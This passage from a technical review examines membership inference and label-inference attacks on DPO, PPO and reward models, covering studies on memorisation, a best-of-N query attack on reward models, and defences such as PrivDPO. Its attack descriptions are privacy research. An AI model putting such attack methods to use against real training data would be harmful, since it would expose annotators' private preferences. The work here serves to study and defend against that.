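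The two datasets also differ in ways unrelated to difficulty. If the IMDB pairs followed the design in the DPO paper, each of the four continuations of an opening appeared in three pairs. The second best would be the chosen answer twice and the rejected answer once, so training would push it in both directions. If the team also split the data by pair and not by opening, a non-member could consist of two continuations that the model had already seen in other pairs, which would be hard to recognise as new with any test. This repetition could have lowered every IMDB score, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the smallest GPT-2 still reached 0.77 on the same data.

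The Stack Exchange data has a milder version of the problem. Hugging Face made up to ten pairs per question and then shuffled the whole collection, so some non-members may share a question, or even an answer, with a member. This overlap would make members harder to distinguish from non-members, so the score of 0.93 may be slightly too low.

Adding the second answer didn't always help on IMDB. With OpenLLaMA-7B, the chosen answers alone gave 0.59 and the rejected answers alone 0.61, but the whole record gave 0.50. If DPO moved the ratios for both answers in a training record in the same direction, subtracting one from the other would cancel most of the signal. A tester should therefore check each answer separately as well as the difference.

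#### Model size

Feng and colleagues conclude that the effect of model size depends on the task. On IMDB, the larger GPT-2 models were harder to attack, which fits the idea that a more capable model learns the general rule sooner. On Stack Exchange, the score rose from 0.90 for the smallest GPT-2 to 0.93 for the largest. That rise is too small to mean much, and the earlier version of the paper shows no trend, with scores of 0.91, 0.89, 0.89 and 0.90 for the same four models in order of size. OpenLLaMA and Mistral also differ from GPT-2 in their pretraining data and design, so the near-chance IMDB scores of these larger models can't be attributed to size alone.

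#### Where PPO did no better than DPO

PPO's advantage over DPO almost disappears on chosen IMDB answers. The test scored 0.611 on the PPO-trained GPT-2 Large and 0.615 on the DPO-trained one. For GPT-2 XL, the scores were 0.59 and 0.62.

One possible reason is where the answers came from. In the DPO paper's version of the data, a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large wrote them. A GPT-2 Large policy would be fairly likely to write the same short continuations again during reinforcement learning, which would let the reward model reinforce a recorded answer. The Stack Exchange answers are longer and were written by people, so a policy would practically never reproduce one by chance. The whole-record score for the PPO-trained GPT-2 Large was still only 0.52, so if the policy retained anything, it was about the text and not about which answer won.

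#### Answer length

In the GPT-2 models trained on IMDB, longer chosen answers were easier to detect, while longer rejected answers were harder to detect. Feng and colleagues point out that the SFT stage had already trained on the chosen answers, so dividing by the SFT model's probability cancels part of the signal. But this cancellation should weaken the trend for chosen answers, and they observed the reverse, so the cause of the difference remains unclear.

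### The SFT baseline

For Mistral-7B on Stack Exchange, Feng and colleagues report a whole-record AUROC of 0.55 for SFT and 0.93 for DPO. This gap would suggest that DPO exposes far more than SFT does only if the SFT model had been trained on the tested records.

Feng and colleagues report in their appendix that SFT used the same 80,000 records as DPO and PPO, though only the prompts and the chosen answers. Developers often use separate data for the two stages. Hugging Face's *Stack-Llama-2*, for example, was trained on one part of the Stack Exchange collection during SFT and another during DPO. If Feng and colleagues had split their data this way, the score of 0.55 would only show that a test can't find records that a model never trained on.

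The SFT model is therefore a real baseline, but the comparison with DPO is uneven. DPO used a learning rate about six times higher and ran for three epochs rather than two. If DPO started from the SFT model, as is usual, the final DPO model had also been trained on each chosen answer five times in total. The reference model must also have differed, because using the SFT model as its own reference would always give a ratio of one. The SFT scores presumably use the pretrained model as the reference.

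A different SFT run could well have scored higher. Hou and colleagues, for instance, reached 0.79 with a simple loss-based test on a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned with LoRA. To find out how much of the difference comes from the DPO loss, researchers would have to continue SFT on the same SFT model for three more epochs at DPO's learning rate, then apply the same test to that model and the DPO model.

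The whole-record score also makes DPO easier to attack than SFT, because it measures the gap between chosen and rejected answers, which DPO trains directly and SFT doesn't. Comparing the methods on chosen answers alone is fairer, since both trained on them. On those answers, the AUROC was still much higher for DPO (0.80) than for SFT (0.53).

For the SFT model, the test scored 0.61 on rejected answers, higher than on the chosen answers SFT trained on, which is hard to explain as memorisation. A rejected answer in one pair can be the chosen answer in another, so the model may have seen some of the rejected answers, but it saw all of the chosen ones. The members and non-members may have differed in some other way, such as length or subject. Running the test on two models that had never trained on any of the records would have revealed such a difference. Without that check, scores around 0.6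 in this study are weak evidence of memorisation.

### What the PPO models had a chance to learn

Feng and colleagues don't say what data they used to train the reward model, and the comparison with PPO depends on that data. If the reward model never trained on the tested records, the PPO policy could not have learned which answer users preferred in them, so a score near 0.5 was almost certain.

The team worked mainly with TRL, Hugging Face's toolkit for this kind of training. Its guide, *Using LLaMA models with TRL*, trains a reward model on 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs and evaluates it on another 50,000. If the team followed the guide, its reward model could have seen all, some or none of the 80,000 records. Feng and colleagues write that PPO used the same data as SFT, but they may mean only the prompts.

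The PPO policy did learn during training, so a failure to learn doesn't explain its low membership inference scores. On Stack Exchange, the average reward of Mistral-7B's answers was −1.95 after SFT, −0.77 after PPO and −1.04 after DPO. If PPO trained against the same reward model that produced these figures, the comparison is biased in PPO's favour, but the policy had clearly changed either way. In Google's study, a failure to learn could still explain the main RLHF result.

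The team also capped the policy's answers at 128 tokens during PPO, so the policy could never receive a reward for writing out a longer recorded answer in full. The cap makes memorisation of long answers even less likely than the reward signal alone would. A developer who allows longer answers would lose this incidental protection.

Despite these gaps, the result is consistent with Google's finding that policies trained through a reward model reproduce very little of the preference data. In this test, the probabilities of the recorded answers also barely revealed which records were in the training data. The missing detail about the reward model is the main reason not to treat 0.52 as a general estimate for PPO.

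### The argument that DPO overfits

Feng and colleagues also argue from theory that the difference is to be expected, because DPO overfits its preference data more than PPO does and overfitting makes a model easier to attack.

The first step adapts an analysis from *Policy Optimization in RLHF* (Li and Xu, 2023). PPO learns a reward explicitly from preference records, and DPO learns one implicitly. *Policy Optimization in RLHF* points out that DPO applies its reward only to the recorded answers, while PPO also uses new answers from the policy. Three errors can keep a policy from being as good as possible. The learned reward may be wrong (ε_r), the prompts may be too few to represent all prompts (ε_x), and the recorded answers may be too few to represent all answers (ε_y). Feng and colleagues derive upper limits on how far each policy's true reward falls short of the best achievable.

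| Method | Shortfall on the training records | Shortfall on new data |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | at most 2ε_r | at most 2ε_r + 2ε_x + 2ε_y |
| PPO | at most 2ε_r + 2ε_y | at most 2ε_r + 2ε_x |

DPO has a lower limit than PPO on the training records and a higher one on new data, which Feng and colleagues interpret as overfitting. For PPO's limit on the training records, the table uses ε_y from the paper's proof, although the paper's statement of the limit has ε_x.

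Upper limits can't establish that DPO overfits more than PPO. If one shortfall is at most 2 and another is at most 4, both could be 1, or the first could be larger. The table is compatible with DPO overfitting more, but also with the two methods overfitting equally.

The derivation also sets β to zero in both methods. For PPO, this removes the KL penalty, although the experiments used a coefficient of 0.1. The change affects DPO more, because its implicit reward is β log(π(y)/π₀(y)). With β at zero, every answer has a reward of zero and the loss stays at 0.69 for any policy. The proof avoids this by treating the implicit reward as already learned and fixed, so the analysis does not closely match the DPO used in the experiments, where β was 0.4.

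For the second step, Feng and colleagues build on a result by Sablayrolles and colleagues from 2019. Under certain assumptions about the randomness of training, the best possible estimate of the probability that a record was in the training data has roughly this form:

membership probability = σ((τ − ℓ) / T)

Here ℓ is the model's loss on the record, and T measures how random the training was. The threshold τ depends on the loss the record would typically have if the model had not been trained on it. A record counts as a likely member when its loss is below τ.

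Calculating τ for each record is impractical, so Feng and colleagues assume it is the same for all of them. The membership probability then depends only on the loss. DPO optimises the reward directly on the recorded answers, so they argue that its loss on a training record is no higher than PPO's, and the membership probability is therefore at least as high.

A single threshold treats predictable and bizarre answers alike, which is the mistake PREMIA's reference model is meant to correct. The inequality also doesn't cover non-members, and a tester needs a difference between members and non-members. On IMDB, DPO quickly learned to separate the answers in records it hadn't seen, so the losses on those records would have been low too. The inequality could hold for every IMDB training record while the test did no better than guessing, which was its result with OpenLLaMA-7B.

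The paper's final theorem gives a lower limit on (τ − ℓ)/T, to show that low training loss guarantees some vulnerability. The limit is the logarithm of a probability minus the scaled loss. It can't rise above zero, because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and the proof assumes that losses are never negative. If the probability is 0.63 and the model fits the record perfectly, the theorem guarantees a membership probability of at least 0.39, which is below the 0.5 a tester would get by tossing a coin.

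Other work makes the overfitting explanation plausible but doesn't prove it. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) shows that RLHF and DPO would both reach the best policy with unlimited preference data, perfect optimisation and sufficiently flexible models. Any gap in quality between them must therefore come from at least one of these conditions not being met. Insufficiently flexible models can cause a gap even with unlimited data, so a worse result from DPO is not by itself evidence of overfitting. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) argues more directly that DPO fits only the preference data it is given and can generalise poorly when that data covers too little.

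Measuring overfitting directly would be more convincing than any of these bounds. After each epoch, researchers could compare how often DPO and PPO models favour the chosen answer in training records and in unseen ones. A gap that was large for DPO on Stack Exchange, but small for DPO on IMDB and for PPO on both datasets, would match the pattern of the membership scores.

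## What reward models memorise from comparisons

The reward model trains directly on people's comparisons, so it is the obvious place to look for memorised preferences, but the Google and Amazon studies tested only policies. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) tested reward models in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* and knew of no earlier study that had. They found that reward models memorise strong preferences and preferences that go against a general pattern, such as a preference for the shorter answer.

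### Twenty-five reward models for each dataset

The team used two public datasets in which people chatted with language models and judged the answers. In PRISM, about 1,400 people rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100, which gave 57,900 pairs. In the English part of Community Alignment (Community for short), about 770 people picked the best of four answers that one model had written. Pairing each winner with each of the three other answers gave 137,000 pairs.

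For each dataset, the team trained 25 reward models from Llama-3.2-1B. Each model trained on a different subset, so that 20 models saw any given pair and the other five did not. The models first trained for one epoch of SFT on chosen answers, then for three epochs with the Bradley-Terry loss.

Verhoeven and colleagues trained their reward models for three epochs, longer than necessary, to study memorisation. Accuracy on validation data peaked after one epoch, at 65 per cent on PRISM and 72 per cent on Community, and then fell to 63 and 69 per cent. A developer who stops after one epoch may get a reward model that memorises less. But the team used LoRA and trained only 2 per cent of the parameters, and full fine-tuning would probably lead to more memorisation.

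### Measuring the effect of a comparison

Verhoeven and colleagues measure counterfactual memorisation of a preference pair as the average Bradley-Terry probability that the chosen answer wins across the 20 models trained on the pair, minus the average across the five that weren't.

Suppose the user with the wedding question had clicked on the champagne answer, and the 20 models trained on the record gave that choice an average probability of 0.95, while the five trained without it gave 0.40. The counterfactual memorisation would be 0.95 − 0.40 = 0.55. Training on the record would have changed a slight preference for juice into a strong preference for champagne.

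The difference alone can be misleading, as two more invented pairs show.

| Pair | Average when trained on it | Average when held out | Counterfactual memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Champagne answer chosen | 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| Juice answer chosen | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.04 |
| One of two opposed political answers chosen | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.04 |

The juice pair has a low score because the models can predict the choice without having seen it, and the political pair has the same low score because the models get it wrong even after training on it. Verhoeven and colleagues distinguish these cases by plotting every pair on a memorisation map, with the average for models trained on the pair on the horizontal axis and the average for the other models on the vertical axis. The juice pair would be at the top right, the political pair at the bottom left and the champagne pair at the bottom right, where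 counterfactual memorisation is highest.

On the real maps, most pairs lie close to the top right corner, and few lie near the bottom right. Extreme memorisation is therefore rare, but the average effect could still be large. If the PRISM models ranked 90 per cent of their training pairs correctly, their training accuracy would be 27 percentage points higher than their validation accuracy. The training loss also dropped sharply at the start of each new epoch, when the models began to see the same pairs again.

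The score for a single pair is imprecise because only five models were trained without it. If the probability for a pair typically varied by 0.2 between models, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of about 0.1. A score of 0.55 would then be clear evidence of memorisation, but a score of 0.1 could easily be noise.

The measure also doesn't isolate one comparison, because the team held out all of a user's data together, about 40 pairs per user in PRISM and almost 180 in Community. A model that trained on the champagne record would also have trained on the same user's other choices, and might have learned from those that this person likes relaxed answers. Verhoeven and colleagues reply that scores vary much more within users than between them, so a user's general taste can't explain most of the variation. But pairs from the same turn share a prompt and often an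 answer, so the models could have learned one pair partly from another. Each score is best read as the effect on one pair of including all of that user's data.

The team repeated the PRISM experiment with a three-billion-parameter model and fewer runs. The scores correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and memorisation was slightly higher. The results are therefore unlikely to be specific to one model size, though developers often use much larger reward models.

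### Which comparisons the models memorised

To find out what memorised pairs have in common, Verhoeven and colleagues described each pair by the differences between its answers, such as length, politeness, emotion and whether the answer complied with the request. They added information about the users and, for PRISM, which model wrote each answer. They trained a small neural network to predict the scores from these features. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the scores that the network explained for pairs it hadn't trained on.

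| Predicted quantity | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Average when trained on the pair | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Average when held out | 0.52 | 0.38 |
| Counterfactual memorisation | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The features explain a substantial part of what reward models memorise, but well under half. Some of the remainder must be noise from the small number of held-out runs. Verhoeven and colleagues acknowledge that these results are only associations. They did not change a feature and retrain the reward models to see whether memorisation changed too.

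#### Strong preferences

If a user rates the juice answer 95 and the champagne answer 10, the preference margin is 85. Reward models that had trained on a pair from PRISM gave the user's choice a higher probability when the margin was larger. For models that had not trained on the pair, the margin made little difference except at the extremes.

Verhoeven and colleagues call this a misallocation of memory. They think a good reward model would handle obvious cases with general rules and memorise only the subtle or controversial ones. But they assume that a large margin means an easy case, and a person can feel strongly about a choice that nobody else could predict. Their own results also give reason to doubt the assumption. If these pairs had been easy for the reward models, the models that hadn't trained on them should also have done better on them.

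The PRISM result may also be partly built into the training. The team included the margin in the loss, dividing margins into four equal groups with values of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They followed Meta's recipe for Llama 2, which subtracts this value from the gap between the two scores. To reach the same loss, a pair in the top group therefore needs a gap one point larger than a pair in the bottom group. A gap of 2 implies a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 3 implies 0.95, so the loss itself demands higher probabilities for strong preferences. (The formula in the paper adds the margin, which would have the opposite effect. This is probably a misprint.)

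Community provides some independent support, because its users gave no ratings and the loss included no margin. Verhoeven and colleagues instead estimated a margin from how consistently different people chose the same answer to the same prompt, and this estimate was again the strongest predictor of memorisation. The estimate is rough, because users received a ready-made prompt only about 2 per cent of the time.

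#### Who wrote the answer and who judged it

The reward models learned to give higher scores to answers from particular language models. Their inputs didn't identify which model had written an answer, so they must have relied on its style. When a PRISM user preferred an answer from a usually unpopular model, reward models trained on that pair predicted the choice fairly well because they had memorised the exception, while the others often got it wrong.

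Verhoeven and colleagues treat the identity of the model that wrote an answer as an artefact of how PRISM was built. That seems too strong, because some models write better answers, and the reward models ranked the 21 models much as users did. The size of the effect also depends on the measure. Model identity made the largest average contribution to the network's predictions of memorisation, almost twice that of the margin, but on its own it explained only 2 per cent of the variation, compared with 21 per cent for the margin.

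In Community, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from people with at most a secondary education. Almost all of these people joined in a second round of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. That round supplied about 13 per cent of users. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in their English or topics, and conclude that the reward models memorised a trait of how the data was collected. A simpler possibility is that these users wanted different things from a chatbot, and there were too few of them for the models to learn a general rule. In either case, a reward model may retain more about individuals in a small group than about those in the majority.

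#### Exceptions to simple rules

Reward models also tend to score long answers above short ones, and answers that comply with a request above refusals. A reward model can predict a user's choice without training on it if the choice fits these tendencies, but if the user prefers the shorter answer or the refusal, the model has to memorise the choice to get it right. In PRISM, reward models also had to memorise users' preferences for answers in a language other than English.

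A second analysis supports this. The team trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal representation of its input into a small number of features, and asked a language model to describe each feature. In the most memorised region of the PRISM map, the chosen answers were typically brief, sometimes a single word. The features in Community were much harder to tell apart, probably because one model had written all the answers.

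These results fit the earlier suggestion that people with unusual preferences are the most exposed.

### Repeated passes over the same data

*Command A* (2025), Cohere's technical report on its commercial language model, describes "high memorisation" in reward models and a catastrophic collapse in performance on a second epoch over the same data. Cohere solved this by training in two stages on different data. The first was a single epoch on about four million lower-quality examples that an ensemble of reward models had relabelled. The second used about 350,000 high-quality examples at a much lower learning rate.

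Cohere also used soft labels, which replace "this answer won" with a target probability. The most reliable comparisons had a target of 0.999, and reliable ties had 0.5. With a target of 0.999, the loss is lowest when the chosen answer scores about 6.9 points higher than the rejected one, so widening the gap further would increase the loss. The ordinary loss puts no limit on the gap, as with DPO.

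The report gives no figures for the collapse and does not test individual records, so memorisation is Cohere's explanation rather than a measured result. OpenAI had a similar problem with InstructGPT, an early model trained by RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) says that OpenAI trained the reward model for one epoch because the model quickly overfitted with more, and its validation loss clearly worsened.

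Repeated training on the same data has harmed other reward models less. In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of how RLHF favours long answers, accuracy on held-out pairs did not fall significantly even after five epochs. The drop of two or three points that Verhoeven and colleagues observed was also mild. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of measure. Suppose a reward model ranks an unseen pair the wrong way round by 0.2 points after one epoch and by 4 points after two. Its accuracy on that pair is unchanged, but the loss rises from 0.8 to 4.0. Accuracy can therefore miss much of the damage that memorisation does to a reward model's scores.

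A reward model doesn't always prefer the chosen answer in pairs it was trained on. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) trained ten reward models on the same data in different orders and averaged their scores. For about a quarter of the training pairs, the average still favoured the rejected answer. The paper suggests that many of these pairs were mislabelled. A tester who assumed that a reward model always agrees with its training data would miss them.

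### Testing a reward model for membership

No published membership inference attack appears to target a reward model directly. Feng and colleagues tested policies, and the abstract of *Auditing Preference-Based Post-Training of LLMs via Strong Membership Inference Attacks* likewise refers to auditing aligned language models.

Such an attack would be simple. The tester would submit the wedding question with each answer and compare the gap between the two scores with the gap from a reference reward model that had not trained on the record. In the invented champagne example, a probability of 0.95 corresponds to a gap of about +2.9 and a probability of 0.40 to a gap of −0.4, so training shifted the gap by 3.3 points. The tester needs only two scores from each model, whereas PREMIA requires the probability of every token in both answers.

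The closest experiment is on safety classifiers, which label conversations as safe or unsafe. Like reward models, they are often language models fine-tuned to output a judgement instead of text. Hughes, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers*, fine-tuned classifiers from four language models with between one and twelve billion parameters. For each conversation, they compared the probability the classifier gave the correct label with the probability from a second classifier trained on different data.

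They then applied the test only to conversations that a third, independent classifier found difficult. A classifier that is confident about a difficult conversation has probably seen the answer before. On a classifier that detects emotional distress, the test with this selection identified 19 per cent of training conversations at a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. That was 3.5 times as many as without the selection, which therefore identified only about 5 per cent, roughly what guessing would achieve.

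The difficult conversations resemble the pairs at the bottom of the memorisation map, which suggests that an attack on a reward model should focus on choices that a reference model gets wrong. LoRA made training data harder to detect on average, but much of the signal on difficult examples remained. Duplicating training examples made them easier to detect, while adding paraphrases made them harder to detect.

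This is still a fairly weak attack. The 19 per cent applies only to the selected conversations, which are part of the training data, and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent is high. If an attacker tested 10,000 difficult conversations, of which 100 were in the training data, the attack would correctly identify 19 and wrongly flag 495. Comparisons may also behave differently from single labelled texts, so the experiment shows that an attack on reward models is plausible, but not how well it would work.

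### Why access to the reward model matters

Google's RLHF policy reproduced reward data at a low rate (0.9 per cent of code lines), but the reward model could have memorised much more without passing it on to the policy. Tests on the policy therefore cannot measure the risk a developer creates by releasing the reward model or letting outsiders query it.

Outsiders can query a reward model without seeing its scores. In best-of-N sampling, a language model writes several answers to a prompt, and the service returns the one that the reward model scores highest. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026), in *Privacy Without Regret*, describe how an attacker could exploit this by writing prompts that are likely to produce answers similar to the two in a suspected record, sending them many times and counting which kind of answer comes back. If training on the record changed the reward model's scores,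 it may also have changed how often each kind comes back.

Their defence adds random noise of scale 2Δ/ε to each score before the service picks a winner. Δ is the most that one person's data could change any score, and ε sets the strength of the privacy guarantee. With Δ = 0.1 and ε = 0.8, the scale is 0.25, and including someone's data can change the probability of any returned answer by a factor of at most e^0.8, or about 2.2. The guarantee weakens as the attacker sends more queries. It also depends on knowing Δ, which is hard to establish for a fine-tuned language model. In the champagne example, the gap moved by 3.3 points, so at least one of the two scores must have moved by more than 1.6.

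The effect of the noise on answer quality varied in Jain and colleagues' experiments, which did not measure whether attacks succeeded. With a weak reward model on school maths problems, ordinary best-of-N sampling made answers about 5 per cent less accurate than not selecting, and the noise removed this loss. With a stronger reward model on multiple-choice questions, best-of-N sampling improved answers by 8.4 per cent without the noise and 3.4 per cent with it.

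Developers can instead protect the comparisons while training the reward model, so that the guarantee also covers any policy trained from its scores. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) keeps a language model fixed and privately trains only a linear layer on top. Weakening the guarantee from ε = 0.5 to ε = 2 raised the share of pairs the reward model ranked correctly only from 58.9 to 59.7 per cent, probably because a linear layer can learn so little.

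A developer who uses RLHF can release the policy and keep the reward model private. With DPO, releasing the policy also releases the implicit reward model, because anyone who can obtain answer probabilities from both the policy and its reference model can calculate the implicit reward gap for any record.

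## Testing whether a model has stored which answer was preferred

In some preference datasets, the prompts and answers are public and only the labels are private. The only private information a model can leak from such data is which answer an annotator preferred. These choices take very little space to store. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (Barbero, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the DPO stage of OLMo 2 used 378,000 preference pairs. A choice between two known answers carries at most one bit, so all the labels would fit into about 47 kilobytes. By Tan and colleagues' estimate, a typical small LoRA adapter could hold about 200 times as much.

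A preference label carries less than one bit of information because it is partly predictable. If a stranger who read the wedding conversation would be 90 per cent confident that the user preferred the juice answer, the user's click carries only about 0.47 bits on average.

To test whether a model has memorised which answer was preferred, a tester has to ask it to pick the preferred answer and then work out how much of its success comes from having seen the label. Extraction tests can't detect this memorisation because they compare the model's output with the recorded text, which is the same whichever answer was preferred.

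### Why accuracy alone proves little

*Does Label Differential Privacy Prevent Label Inference Attacks?* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) shows that any model that has learned its task well will reveal most of its training labels. In one example, an image classifier correctly labelled 86.9 per cent of its training images, although its training method strongly limited the influence of each label. It also correctly labelled 87.6 per cent of images it had never seen, so its accuracy on the training images is no sign of memorisation. In a dataset of online adverts, about 97 per cent of the labels are "no click", so an attacker who always guesses "no click" will be right that often without consulting a model.

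Wu and colleagues therefore subtract the accuracy of the best guess someone could make knowing the data in general but not having seen the labels. *Auditing Privacy Mechanisms via Label Inference Attacks* (Busa-Fekete, Muñoz Medina and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar measure called reconstruction advantage. Nobody knows the best possible guess about which chatbot answer a person will prefer, so a test on preference data has to estimate it.

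### The memorisation advantage

Jiang and colleagues do this with a simple attack. The attacker has the prompt and both answers but doesn't know which one won. For each answer, the attacker calculates how much training has raised its log-probability:

score(y) = log π(y) − log π_base(y)

Here π is the trained model and π_base is the pretrained model before any SFT or DPO. The attacker guesses that the answer with the higher score was preferred. The score uses the same information as DPO's implicit reward.

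The attacker then repeats the attack on test pairs that the model did not train on. For comparison, the attacker also guesses both sets of labels using the pretrained model alone, by picking whichever answer it finds more probable. If A(π, train) is the share of training labels guessed correctly with model π, the memorisation advantage is:

[A(π, train) − A(π_base, train)] − [A(π, test) − A(π_base, test)]

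With invented numbers, an attacker might get these results:

| | Training pairs | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 75% | 68% |
| Pretrained model | 55% | 53% |
| Gain from training | 20 points | 15 points |

The attacker guesses about three quarters of the training labels correctly, but the trained model also picks the winner in 68 per cent of the test pairs, whose labels it can't have stored. Two points of this seven-point gap arise because the training pairs were slightly easier to guess in the first place, which leaves a memorisation advantage of only five points.

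The pretrained model makes little difference to this calculation if the developer split the data at random. Its accuracy will be almost the same on both sets, so the formula reduces to training accuracy minus test accuracy. The pretrained model is also a crude check on whether one set is easier, because every extra token lowers an answer's log-probability and the model will mostly pick the shorter answer. A model trained in the same way on different pairs would be a much better check.

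### Ordinary DPO against private DPO

Jiang and colleagues ran the attack on models trained for one epoch on three public datasets: Anthropic HH, the Reddit summaries and UltraFeedback. They compared ordinary DPO with PrivDPO, their own version, which adds noise to protect the labels. A lower privacy budget ε means more noise and stronger protection. The figures are memorisation advantages in percentage points.

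| Method | Anthropic HH | Reddit summaries | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 9.76 | 7.36 | 9.58 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 1.02 |
| PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.85 |

An advantage of 7 to 10 points after a single pass over the data is substantial. Among 100,000 training pairs, it would mean 7,000 to 10,000 extra correct guesses. The average doesn't show whose labels these are, but if policies resemble reward models, a disproportionate share would come from people whose choices went against a general pattern.

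The differences among the low scores are too small to interpret. With 2,000 test pairs, for instance, sampling error alone would be about one percentage point. Jiang and colleagues also trained most of their models only once and don't say which one produced these figures.

The high scores may not come from DPO alone, because ordinary SFT on chosen answers also leaks labels. Jiang and colleagues pointed this out and gave their private models an SFT stage that trains equally on both answers, but the ordinary DPO model in their main comparison had the usual SFT stage. The attack measures all changes since the pretrained model, including those from SFT.

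The comparison therefore combines two changes, private DPO and balanced SFT. Running the attack on the usual SFT model would show how much of the 7 to 10 points was present before DPO. Running it on a model trained with balanced SFT and then ordinary DPO would show how much DPO adds on its own.

### Tests with a known baseline

Random labels avoid the problem of estimating the best guess. *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* (Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier work that planted canaries with randomly chosen labels. For preference data, a researcher could toss a coin to choose the preferred answer in each of 1,000 pairs, then train the model on them with the rest of the data. Nothing in the text predicts a coin toss, so a model that has stored none of these labels will get about 500 right and is very unlikely to get 560 right by chance.

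Half of these random labels will contradict what most people would choose, and reward models memorise exceptions most strongly. The test may therefore overestimate how well a model stores ordinary choices. It would measure the risk more accurately for people with unusual preferences.

Kalemaj and colleagues developed a test that does not alter the training data. After training, an auditor tosses a coin for each record and shows the attacker either the real label or a substitute drawn from a second model's predictions. The attacker guesses which it is. If the substitutes are realistic, an attacker who learns nothing from the trained model will be right half the time.

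In the wedding example, suppose the user really clicked on the champagne answer. The second model, which was not trained on the record, gives champagne a 10 per cent chance of winning, while the trained model gives it 70 per cent. An attacker who sees the label "champagne" should guess that it is real, because a substitute label would rarely be champagne and the trained model gives that answer an unexpectedly high probability. Kalemaj and colleagues multiply the difference between the two probabilities by a factor that favours surprising labels, then let the attacker make no guess on doubtful records.

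On image labels and advert clicks, the test found about as much leakage as a membership test that required holding records out of training. The test would be harder to apply to preferences, because the second model has to imitate people's choices convincingly. If it were too confident, its substitutes would follow the general pattern more often than real people's choices do. The attacker could then spot some substitutes without using the trained model, and the test would overstate the leakage.

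### What preference privacy guarantees

Label differential privacy limits how much a record's label, but not its text, can affect the outcome of training, and Jiang and colleagues call their version for DPO "preference privacy". Take two records with the same prompt and answers but opposite labels. For any possible outcome of training:

Pr(outcome | juice won) ≤ e^ε · Pr(outcome | champagne won)

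The same must hold with the labels swapped. The trained model can therefore change an attacker's odds by a factor of at most e^ε, which is about 1.65 at ε = 0.5 and 2.72 at ε = 1. An attacker who starts with no idea which answer won can become at most 62 per cent confident at ε = 0.5, or 73 per cent at ε = 1. Preference privacy does not protect labels that are easy to guess without the model. An attacker who was already 90 per cent sure of juice would end up between 85 and 94 per cent sure at ε = 0.5.

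Wu and colleagues prove that label privacy limits an attacker's advantage over the best label-free guess to 1 − 2/(1 + e^ε), which is 24 percentage points at ε = 0.5 and 46 at ε = 1. With only two possible labels, the limit is half that, 12 and 23 points, because blind guessing already succeeds half the time.

Ordinary DPO scored below 10 points in the attack by Jiang and colleagues, although it has no privacy guarantee. This score and the limit for ε = 0.5 use slightly different baselines, but a method can score below that limit without providing that level of privacy. Jiang and colleagues describe the attack as a sanity check. The evidence for the guarantee is the mathematical proof, and a stronger attack might detect much more memorisation in the ordinary DPO model.

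### How the noise hides the label

PrivDPO relies on the fact that a record's label affects only one number in its DPO gradient, even in a model with billions of parameters. Let v be the direction that makes the juice answer more probable relative to the champagne answer. If juice won, DPO moves the model's weights along v by an amount proportional to ψ = σ(−m), the factor that shrinks as the margin m grows. If champagne won, the amount is proportional to ψ − 1, which is negative, so the weights move the opposite way. At the start of training, these multipliers are +0.5 and −0.5.

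If juice won, PrivDPO replaces the multiplier ψ with one of two random values:

- ψ + 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1)
- ψ − 1 − 1/(e^ε − 1), with probability 1/(e^ε + 1)

At the start of training with ε = 0.5, the multiplier is +2.04 with a probability of 62 per cent and −2.04 with a probability of 38 per cent. If champagne had won, the multiplier would take the same two values with the probabilities swapped. Even someone who saw the exact update could conclude only that one label was 1.65 times as likely as the other to have produced it.

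The two values still average 0.5, so training moves in the right direction over many records. For a single record, though, the update is about four times its usual size and goes in the wrong direction 38 per cent of the time. Jiang and colleagues trained in batches of 64 records, which averages out much of this noise.

An older method, randomised response, flips each label with a probability of 1/(e^ε + 1) and then trains as usual. At ε = 0.5, it also flips 38 per cent of the labels, but it doesn't enlarge the updates to compensate. The average multiplier becomes ψ − 0.38, which falls to zero when the margin reaches 0.5. At that margin, the updates from flipped and unflipped labels cancel out on average.

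With randomised response, if the developer randomly flips labels once and keeps only the flipped version, the privacy guarantee covers any model trained on that version, including a reward model. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) analyses this kind of label noise for both RLHF and DPO. PrivDPO depends on the exact form of the DPO loss, so it doesn't carry over directly to IPO.

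### What the protection costs

Jiang and colleagues report quality separately for three models, each with about three billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of test pairs in which training raised the chosen answer's probability by a larger factor than the rejected answer's.

| Dataset | Model | PrivDPO, ε = 0.5 | PrivDPO, ε = 1 | Ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH | Pythia-2.8B | 56.9 | 59.8 | 62.5 |
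| | Qwen2.5-3B | 59.4 | 63.6 | 64.8 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 61.1 | 64.9 | 66.2 |
| Reddit summaries | Pythia-2.8B | 61.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 65.7 | 67.1 | 67.5 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 67.7 | 68.9 | 70.1 |
| UltraFeedback | Pythia-2.8B | 62.8 | 65.8 | 66.0 |
| | Qwen2.5-3B | 68.2 | 70.8 | 71.8 |
| | Llama-3.2-3B | 67.3 | 68.8 | 71.5 |

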